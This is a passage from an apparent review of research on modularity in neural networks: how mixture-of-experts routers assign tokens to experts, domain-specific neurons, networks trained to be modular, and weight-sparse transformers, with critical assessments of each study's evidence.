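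Tokens can go to the same experts without having similar hidden states. A token with the hidden state (4, 2) is far from (2, 1), but its scores are 4, 2, 0 and −2, so it also goes to experts 1 and 2. In the middle layers of five models, real token pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes didn't. These results support only the "sufficient" part of the abstract's claim that similarity of hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity of expert use. Even that part has exceptions, because an expert is either in the top *k* or left out. If two experts are chosen and the second and third scores are 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them.

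The bound follows from the router's design, so it holds for any linear router and doesn't explain why a particular expert handles medical text. Explaining that would also require explaining why medical tokens have similar hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept this and conclude that understanding expert specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states.

Their second result concerns load balancing. Suppose each hidden state consists of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own. The shared part pushes every token towards the same experts, which the balancing loss penalizes. The router can avoid the penalty by giving the shared part the same score for every expert, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the top-*k* choice nor the weights. They prove this for a simplified model with small scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states within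 a text become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, and the router responds weakly to the shared direction. A model trained without a balancing loss didn't show this suppression, although it also used a different optimizer.

Hidden states depend on more than subject matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared which experts handled most of the tokens in each of the solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of about 0.6, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by one model. The writing model's style seems to have influenced routing about as much as the problem did.

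Routing can also change between processing a prompt and generating an answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article on the history of Wimbledon used identical experts as prompts, but the experts began to differ once the model started its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts but by much more on answers. They suspect that gpt-oss's fixed answer format causes the difference between prompts and answers, because they didn't see it in a non-reasoning model.

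### A few experts that serve nearly every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of experts instead of single ones in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and calculated each expert's average routing weight in each domain.

The top experts for different domains were nearly the same, with an average overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, where each set has eight experts, two domains therefore shared more than seven, while two random sets would share one on average. The paper defines a "standing committee" as a small group of experts that rank high in more than 80% of the domains and keep a stable rank. In the layers it lists, the committees had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the total routing weight. Words such as "which",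 "suppose" and "the" often activated committee members, while technical terms activated a changing set of other experts.

However, *The Illusion of Specialization* normally recorded routing weights only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so the committee may partly reflect the format. The Wimbledon example shows that late layers can use the same experts for very different prompts. The last token is also a tiny part of the text, which may explain how a committee can exist despite load balancing. The balancing loss evens out the experts' total use across all tokens, so an expert that dominates at the end of questions can still have an ordinary share overall.

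To test whether the committee matters, Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked its experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy on the exam fell from 39% to 12% in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. Blocking these experts clearly had a large effect, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare it with blocking an equal number of other experts. The committee's membership also depended on how many experts OLMoE could use for each token. When they changed this number from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained, and when they changed it to 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

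### Narrow tasks or unrelated topics

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that many experts have narrow roles. They labeled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it made its largest single contribution to the residual stream, measured as the routing weight times the length of its output. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role, based on these passages and the words the expert promoted most.

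Some of the descriptions were very specific. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in its second layer helps complete chemical names, such as those ending in "-amine", and another promotes words typical of patents. An expert in a late layer of Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets, rather than in domains, such as mathematics.

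The researchers tested the labels in two ways. First, a language model had to use an expert's label to identify which of 20 passages activated that expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed passages and false alarms. Half of the passages did activate the expert, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Second, they wrote new prompts to fit the labels of 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE and measured how much each expert contributed to the expected next word. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight.

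The second test is weaker than it appears. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so being in the top eight means little more than being chosen by the router. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was absent from the top eight 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random. The evidence comes from the contrast with prompts that fit the label, on which the router consistently chose the expert.

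Herbst and colleagues also measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average, dividing the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts do narrow tasks. Finer divisions tend to produce larger differences because merging groups hides some of them, but the number of groups alone can't explain why this gap grew sharply in the late layers.

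Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert specializes in several narrow, unrelated topics. They call this superposed specialization, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. To test it, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

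If an expert covered a single coherent topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group. If the features were random and the groups equal in size, they would fall into

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

groups on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, so an expert's features were more closely related than random ones but much closer to random than to a single topic. One expert, for instance, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

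One group is a very strict standard for a domain expert, because a coherent field such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. Real groups differ in size, which would bring the figure for random features below 16.6 and put the experts even closer to random.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour experts that handle a mixture of topics. First, two topics that rarely occur together interfere little, as in the two-feature example of superposition, so one expert can serve both. Second, a load-balancing loss evens out the use of experts, so if it is applied over a small batch about one or two subjects, it spreads each subject over many experts.

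The RouterInterp descriptions of experts also scored higher than those produced by the method of Herbst and colleagues on a harder test, in which only 15% of passages were positive. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test. The RouterInterp descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while those from the other method scored 0.38 and 0.31. So even the better descriptions left much of the routing unexplained.

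The two studies differ mainly in which tokens they count. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where its contribution was largest, while Lasy and colleagues tried to predict every token the router sent to it. An expert could have one main job, for which its output is especially large, and many smaller ones. The first method would find the main job, and the second would find a mixture.

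### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream over a set of texts:

importance = √(Σ (*p* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖

For each token, *p* is the routing weight of the neuron's expert and *a* is the neuron's activity, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the fixed pattern the neuron adds to the stream. If two neurons have patterns of the same length, one with an activity of 3 in an expert with a weight of 0.2 therefore contributes less than one with an activity of 1 in an expert with a weight of 0.8.

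One study collected nine groups of texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and split each group into two halves. In six models, it then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, while different groups shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. These percentages are shares of one set, so they look higher than the Jaccard overlaps in earlier sections. The equivalent Jaccard overlaps are about 0.41 to 0.59 within a group and 0.08 to 0.13 between groups.

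The higher figure can't be compared directly with the 12.9% overlap that Han and colleagues found within domains, because they compared different tasks in the same domain, while Zhou and colleagues compared two samples of the same kind of text. The higher figure mostly shows that the method gives stable results. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of specialization, but subject doesn't fully explain it. Multiple-choice questions and longer written answers on the same subject shared only about 35% of their neurons, averaged over four cut-offs, so task format also matters a lot.

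Each domain's neurons were concentrated in certain experts, though those experts also held neurons from other domains. At the strictest cut-off, the top 1% of neurons, a tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of a domain's neurons. Zhou and colleagues checked whether this concentration alone could produce the overlap within domains. They calculated how much two sets would overlap if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher, so the same neurons recurred within the experts.

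To compare domains, they counted only neurons that appeared in the set for just one group of texts. For a given group, between 13% and 23% of the experts in a layer contained an unusually high share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent these experts a larger share of the tokens from their own group of texts than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points overall and by close to 20 points in three of the six models. This helps to explain both sides of the 2024 dispute, because a router can favour certain experts for mathematics even though those experts also contain neurons for other subjects.

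Most of this evidence concerns how much neurons contribute to the stream, not what the model needs them for. Pruning comes closer to a causal test, and it suggests that some abilities depend heavily on which neurons remain. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons from the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing which to keep by their importance across eleven kinds of text. The pruned model solved only 0.6% and 4% of the problems in two programming benchmarks. When they chose the neurons using only five kinds of text that require written answers, the scores rose to 63% and 67%, and the model kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice questions.

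Zhou and colleagues also ranked neurons by importance throughout OLMoE's training. Between neighbouring saved versions during pretraining, the neuron rankings had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the expert rankings. These small changes accumulated, and the neuron rankings in the first and last pretraining versions had a correlation of only 0.34. Later training changed little, apart from the first round of supervised fine-tuning. Some of the difference between neurons and experts is to be expected, as with the groups of neurons that Zhang and colleagues followed through training. But neurons also changed rank during periods when at most 5% of the routing load shifted between experts, so experts can keep changing internally while routing is stable.

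### Routes that training never tries

If experts have different strengths, the router's choices should matter, and researchers can test whether those choices are good. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 alternatives to the set of experts chosen in the last layer, each the same size and drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They compared the probabilities that the 33 sets gave to the actual next token.

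For 79% of tokens, the alternative sets of experts gave the right token an average probability above 90%, and the choice of set hardly mattered. For the hardest 7%, the average was 50% or lower. On these tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time. It gave the right token an average probability of 40%, while the best alternative gave it 61%.

The gap of 20 points overstates how bad the router is, because the researchers picked the best alternative after seeing the answer, and the highest of 33 varied results will nearly always be well above a typical one. The router's choice was the best in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 3% expected by chance, but it was among the top ten in 37%, compared with 30% expected by chance. Its choice therefore seems to be about average on hard tokens. The alternatives are random variations on that choice, so they are more likely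 to produce both the best and the worst results.

In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues found some evidence that better routing was possible. They retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters, to prefer sets of experts that had done better on hard tokens. Success rates on two sets of competition problems rose slightly in both models they tried. They call this "a minimal existence check". The gap between the chosen and best sets on hard tokens stayed at about 20 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the gap can be closed.

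Ordinary training gives the router little help with such choices. In the four-expert example, experts 3 and 4 don't run, so the language-modelling loss doesn't measure whether they would have done better on that token. The balancing loss could make the router use them more often, but it depends only on totals, not on which tokens suit them. An early and fairly arbitrary division of work could therefore persist. If so, the specialties that researchers find in experts may depend partly on how training started.

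In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) studied how load balancing affects specialization in a setting where they could define good specialization in advance. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with mostly different scripts. Each model had one layer with 32 experts, four of which ran for each token, so each language could have four experts of its own. They measured purity, the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts. They counted only tokens that clearly belonged to one language, because digits and punctuation occur in all eight.

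For comparison, they built a reference router that sent the clearly language-specific half of the tokens to their language's four experts and let the rest go to any expert. It reached a lower loss than any router that had to learn the division. Forcing every token to follow the language division gave worse results than every other method, including fully learned routing. So even in a task designed to split cleanly, some of the work was better shared between languages.

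Falke and colleagues then trained 98 models with different kinds and strengths of load balancing. The method mattered little, but the amount of text over which the model had to use its experts evenly mattered a lot. If the model must balance its experts within a single Korean article, it has to spread Korean over all 32 of them. If it balances over 64 articles at once, it can send Korean to four experts and other languages to the rest. Falke and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in a model 35 times larger. They note that many training programs balance by default only over the text on one device, which may be a single sequence. Some of the mixing that researchers find in large models might therefore come from this setting rather than from the nature of language.

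### Where the accounts agree

Most of these findings could be true of the same expert. For example, one of 64 experts in a layer might have 1,000 neurons, of which sixty matter mainly for C code, another sixty mainly for recipes, and many of the rest for common words. The router sends this expert 20% of code tokens, 18% of recipe tokens and about 12% of everything else, close to the average of 12.5%. Counting its tokens by subject would show only a mild preference, since code and recipes are a small part of all text. Features that predict its routing would point to two unrelated topics. The passages with its largest outputs might all be code, so a label based on them would be narrow. Studying its neurons would reveal two fairly distinct sets.

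The accounts mostly agree when they describe the same unit and the same tokens. Whole experts rarely specialize in one broad subject, but many contain neurons with clearer specialties, and routing is moderately correlated with these. In six models, the correlation between an expert's concentration of neurons specialized for a domain and the strength of the router's preference for that expert in that domain ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. It fell to 0.16–0.38 when Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how often the router used each expert. The geometry account is compatible with these findings because it concerns how hidden states determine routing, not what the experts do with them.

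The remaining disagreement is about whether an expert has one main job, and routing data alone probably can't settle it. A double dissociation between groups of experts would be more direct evidence. The nearest existing evidence comes from pruning. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which a model lost half of its experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Zhou and colleagues tested two models that the same research group had pruned by removing whole experts. Both had lost more of their ability to answer knowledge questions than of their ability to write answers, so the removed experts mattered more for knowledge questions. A double dissociation would also require a second group of experts whose removal had the opposite effect.

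## Networks trained to be modular

Researchers can also test how modular ordinary training makes a network by adding a pressure towards modules and comparing the result with a network trained without it. If the two differ greatly in structure, ordinary training wasn't already producing the structure that the pressure encourages. If the modular network performs about as well as the other, a modular solution was available, but ordinary training gave it little advantage over less modular ones.

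The comparison covers only the kind of structure that the pressure targets, so an ordinary network could still have divisions of another kind.

### Penalizing connections between groups

The most direct approach is to penalize the connections between groups of neurons. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into groups and defined clusterability as

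*C* = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

In the six-neuron graph from the clustering section, with weights of 0.8 inside the groups and 0.2 between them, *C* is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. In a network without modular structure, *C* is about 1/*k* for *k* equal groups.

Golechha and colleagues first measured ordinary networks, using a method based on the normalized cut to find the groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier divided into two groups, *C* was 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. If every connection inside the groups had a strength of 1, a *C* of 0.6 would mean that every connection between them had a strength of about 0.82. Results for a small Pythia model were similar. They call such groups "highly enmeshed".

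They then trained networks to minimize the usual loss minus λ*C*, with λ = 40 and four equal groups fixed arbitrarily in advance. A one-layer transformer still solved a modular addition task completely when all of its components were fully clusterable. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the circuit for a class contained 61% more parameters on average without the added loss than with it. The added loss applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 connections, so losing those connections can't explain most of this difference. The rest of the network probably reorganized.

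However, the groups did not become more specialized. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing trucks, but arbitrary groups in the ordinary network also favoured particular classes. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a small language model, on chemistry questions, neither version had groups that specialized in a type of question, and the modular version performed worse. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that separating a network's wiring is usually not enough to make its parts specialize in different functions.

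The added loss may also leave less room for superposition. The number of nearly independent directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width, so dividing the layer into blocks reduces this number sharply. The theorem that Golechha and colleagues use guarantees room for

*e*^(ε²*n*/8)

directions in a layer of *n* neurons, where ε is the tolerated distortion. With ε = 0.5, that is about 8.9 million for 512 neurons, but only about 220 in total for four separate blocks of 128. These are guarantees, not upper limits, so they give only a rough idea of how much capacity a network loses.

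### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the weights unrestricted and made groups of neurons compete for images instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide a layer into *K* modules, usually four.
2. For each image, measure how strongly each module responds, and convert the responses into probabilities with a softmax.
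3. Keep the module with the strongest response and set the output of the others to zero.
4. Add two terms to the loss. One rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards equal use of the modules across images.

The reward for equal use works like load balancing and prevents one module from being used for every image. The added terms don't use the image labels, so any link between modules and classes has to develop during training.

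The researchers measured this link by mutual information, which is zero if knowing the winning module reveals nothing about the class. With four modules, it can be at most ln 4, or about 1.39. The results below are for a classifier with 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. For the two networks without competition, the "winner" is the group of neurons with the strongest response.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Information about the class |
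|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.04 |
| With clusterability loss | 57.7 | 0.05 |
| With competition | 57.8 | 0.65 |

Competition therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made the choice of module about 18 times as informative. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 modules, specialization was finer, but accuracy fell to 56.8%.

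Ablation shows a smaller change. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won it most often, then removed each module and compared the damage to its own classes with the damage to the other classes.

| Training and layer | Loss on the module's own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
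| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, where the information had risen so much, the difference hardly changed. Arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network already mattered more for some classes than for others. Competition had a clear causal effect in the third layer, where the difference nearly tripled. Removing a module there still lowered accuracy on the other classes by 9 points, so this isn't a clean double dissociation.

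A control experiment showed that modules can specialize without becoming independent. When the researchers used the same added loss but kept all four modules active during training, the modules still became associated with particular classes. But they had learned to rely on one another, and accuracy dropped when only the winning module ran at test time. A network could therefore pass the first of the three tests in the opening section and fail the third.

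Competition in the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy, while in later layers it left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly, although these comparisons used only one run each. Rossigneux and Haroun think that features in the first of these layers are still too general to divide. The networks that Dobs and colleagues trained on faces and objects also separated the two tasks mainly in the final stages.

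### Telling the network what the parts are for

In a mixture-of-experts model, the boundaries between parts already exist, so researchers can add a pressure on the router instead. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first ask whether a model could in principle give every task its own expert. They define a task as a set of sentence templates and a table of facts. For example, the template "… is in …" and the pairs Paris/France and Madrid/Spain produce "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain".

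They prove that a transformer with one layer can predict such sentences as accurately as desired. One attention head passes on information about the template and the position in it, and a second passes on the subject, such as "Paris". The router reads only the template information and uses it to select the expert for that task. The expert needs at most

*L* × (number of templates) + *N*

neurons, where *L* is the maximum length of a template and *N* is a limit on the number of facts. For five templates of up to ten words and fewer than 200 facts, this is 250 neurons, however many other tasks the model handles.

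Nandakumar and colleagues prove a similar result for an ordinary transformer. Its single MLP block can contain a separate group of neurons for each task, with the other groups inactive during that task. So both designs can be perfectly modular on this kind of data, but the proofs don't show that training would find these solutions.

Their experiment suggests that it usually wouldn't. They trained one-layer mixture-of-experts models on sentences built from real facts, such as people's birthplaces, and compared three losses. With next-token prediction alone, the tokens of each task were spread over the experts without a clear pattern. Adding a load-balancing loss didn't change this. The third version assigned an expert to each task in advance and added

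router loss = −(average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the router gives to the assigned expert. Most tasks then went mainly to one expert. Accuracy was similar in all three versions, and slightly higher with the router loss when there were more experts. As in Clune and colleagues' simulations, modular and non-modular solutions seem to be about equally good here. The sentences are far simpler than real text, though, and the models had only one layer.

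In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) also chose the specialties in advance, this time for a larger language model. They split the layers of a pretrained model into four experts, based on brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning, then trained it further with a curriculum designed to make the experts specialize. Removing an expert selectively impaired performance in its domain, and sending tokens to a particular expert steered the model's answers. They report that the model matched or outperformed comparable models on mathematical and general reasoning and on similarity to human behaviour.

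AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the experts with tests from brain imaging, like the one used to find language neurons in ordinary models. According to their project page, the language test picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out the logic expert. The test for understanding other people's thoughts did not pick out the social expert, which they attribute to the small number of test items. Social reasoning was also the least clearly separated domain in the ordinary models that Han and colleagues studied, so the failure might have a deeper cause than the number of items.

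This study provides little evidence about emergent modularity, because the researchers chose the number of experts and the function of each. It does show that a pretrained model can adopt a brain-like division of labour without an obvious loss of ability.

### Experts shared by a whole document

Most pretraining text doesn't come with task labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, used document boundaries instead, on the assumption that the tokens of a document usually concern the same subject. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every token can go to any expert. In EMO, all the tokens of a document must choose from a shared pool:

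pool = the *d* experts with the highest average of *p*ₜ over all tokens *t* in the document

Here *p*ₜ is the list of probabilities the router assigns to the experts for token *t*. For tokens in that document, the layer then sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

As an example, suppose that a layer has four experts, the pool has two places, and each token uses one expert. The document has three tokens:

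| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 3 would have gone to expert 4, but it now uses expert 2, whose rescaled probability is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. In the real model, a pool might contain 32 of the 128 experts in a layer, with each token using eight. Other documents can have other pools.

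The pool size *d* varies at random between documents, from eight experts to all of them. When Wang, Bhagia and Min fixed it at 32 in a shorter training run, the model scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. With a random pool size, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

Load balancing over only a few documents at a time interferes with the shared pools of experts, much as Falke and colleagues' tests with eight languages suggest. Training was unstable until the researchers balanced expert use over a larger set of documents.

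EMO and a standard model with the same design each trained on 1 trillion tokens, then went through a short final phase. The table shows their scores with all experts available.

| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five tests with written answers | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

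Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two as matched, but EMO was slightly worse on every measure except MMLU, and the same was true in a run with 130 billion tokens. The restriction therefore probably lowers scores slightly, by up to about two points.

The difference was much larger when the researchers kept only some of the experts. For each subject, they used a few example questions to find the experts the router favoured most and removed the rest. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost 3 points and the standard model 15. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so losing 15 points would leave the standard model with little ability on it. Random subsets of EMO's experts also did badly, so the chosen experts were the relevant ones.

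The kind of specialization also changed. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens into 32 clusters by their routing. In the standard model, the clusters matched types of words, such as prepositions and proper names, while in EMO they matched subjects, such as health or US politics. A language model named these clusters and the researchers chose their number, so the labels deserve some caution. A second comparison used 24 subject categories that people had defined. For most pairs of categories, the similarity of expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

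These tests show that a subset of experts is nearly sufficient for its subject, but they don't show a double dissociation. On MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, which the averages above leave out, small subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is some indirect evidence of separation. Wang, Bhagia and Min consider this weakness a natural property of a modular model, since no small group of experts covers everything.

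They also tested whether a standard model could become modular late in training. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens in the usual way, then introduced the shared pools for a final 50 billion, about 5% of the total. With 32 experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, 3.5 points below its full score, while a model trained with pools throughout lost 1.4 points. So the late change produced much of the benefit. Either the ordinary model already had some of the necessary specialization but its routing didn't use it, or experts can reorganize quickly.

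### Weights that are mostly zero

All of these methods fix the boundaries between groups in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed no groups and instead limited the number of connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also kept only about a quarter of the activity values at each point, a milder restriction.

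Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To measure how easy the models were to understand, they used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

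The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so they are also involved in other computations.

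A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is evidence that dense models use a similar method, although another method could have the same weakness.

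The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues say they are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". When the total number of parameters was held constant, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improved both the circuits and the predictions, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult.

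Some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, particularly in more complex tasks. The researchers chose the three circuits they explained in detail because these looked simple.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable function on their own, but that this isn't true of dense models, including a small Pythia model.

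Several tasks could use the same few units, so small circuits are not necessarily separate. The 16-fold difference shows that ordinary training spreads each simple task over far more connections than the task needs. It is weaker evidence about how much the circuits for different tasks overlap.

To connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and the translations were trained to make the two models correspond.

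### The default

These comparisons suggest that ordinary training produces only weak modules at the level of whole experts and groups of connected neurons, since the clusterability loss, the router loss and EMO's shared pools all substantially changed the structure they targeted. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports similar evidence for Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. The researchers chose their test and the families of experts in advance, and found that the experts' apparent modularity mostly disappeared in ablations.

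It is less clear what ordinary training produces at the level of neurons, because none of these interventions shows that ordinary models lack the specialized neurons that Han and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found. EMO may mostly gather neurons with similar specialties into the same experts, which would help explain why pools introduced at the end of training worked fairly well. Comparing the neurons in EMO's experts with those in the standard model would test this.

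The induced modules only partly match the specialization in ordinary models. EMO's experts specialize by subject, as the important neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models partly do. Rossigneux and Haroun's modules specialize by broad class of object, while Hod and colleagues found that the natural clusters in image classifiers mostly handle features that many classes share. Finding a module in a network trained to be modular is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary network contains a hidden version of it.

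Dividing a network into a few large parts lowered performance by at most a few points in most of these experiments, so ordinary training may not produce such parts simply because it doesn't reward them. Removing nearly all the connections made networks far less efficient. Part of that inefficiency comes from hardware and training methods that suit dense networks, so it doesn't directly measure how much a network gains by sharing its units.

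## What partial modularity means for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Most of its methods explain a network piece by piece, in the hope that the pieces will eventually explain the whole. The argument for working this way has three premises:

1. The network divides into parts.
2. Researchers can describe each part by itself.
3. The descriptions add up to an explanation of the whole network.

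If all three were true, a researcher could read a large model much like a long computer program, one function at a time. But a network can satisfy some of the premises and not others. Suppose that one neuron detects *x*, another detects *y*, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Each neuron is easy to describe. But adding *x* raises the output when *y* is absent and lowers it when *y* is present, so on average *x* has no effect. The two descriptions don't explain the output unless the researcher also describes how the neurons combine.

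### Choosing the parts

Whether a network divides into parts depends on the unit of analysis. The studies of many tasks found that two tasks can use different neurons and still rely on the same MLP blocks. The candidate units all have different weaknesses.

| Unit | Source of the boundaries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The architecture | One neuron can serve unrelated features, and one feature can spread over many neurons |
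| Attention heads and MLP blocks | The architecture | A block contains thousands of neurons with different uses, and a head can do different things in different tasks |
| Experts | The architecture, with roles that develop in training | Most handle a mixture of topics |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A second network trained on the model's activity | They miss some of the activity, and their boundaries depend on the training settings |
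| Weight components | A decomposition of the model's weights | They may need grouping into larger mechanisms, and the evidence comes mainly from small networks |

A sparse autoencoder takes the activity at one place in the model, a list of numbers *x*, and rebuilds it as a sum of fixed directions *d*ᵢ. Each direction stands for one feature, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is. Training minimizes

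‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where the *f*ᵢ can't be negative. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, which keeps most features at zero. Researchers then work out what each feature means from the passages that activate it most.

The penalty can put the boundaries in the wrong place. Suppose a model represents "red" and "apple" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the autoencoder's training text mentions only red apples. Two separate features would each have an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red apple" feature along the combined direction would rebuild the model's activity just as well for a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the autoencoder would learn one feature even if the model could use the two directions separately. As with clustering, the method also doesn't find a natural number of parts, because researchers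 choose how many features to allow and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones.

Features also describe what is present in the activity, but not the mechanism that computes it. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the weights instead. It splits each weight matrix into many simple matrices that add up to the original, and estimates how much each one matters for a given input. It then removes random amounts of the matrices that seem unimportant for that input, and adjusts the decomposition to keep the network's output the same.

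The earlier network that stored the sum and difference of two inputs shows how this can help. Its first weight matrix splits into a component for *x* and a component for *y*:

(1/√2) [1 1; 1 −1] = (1/√2) [1 0; 1 0] + (1/√2) [0 1; 0 −1]

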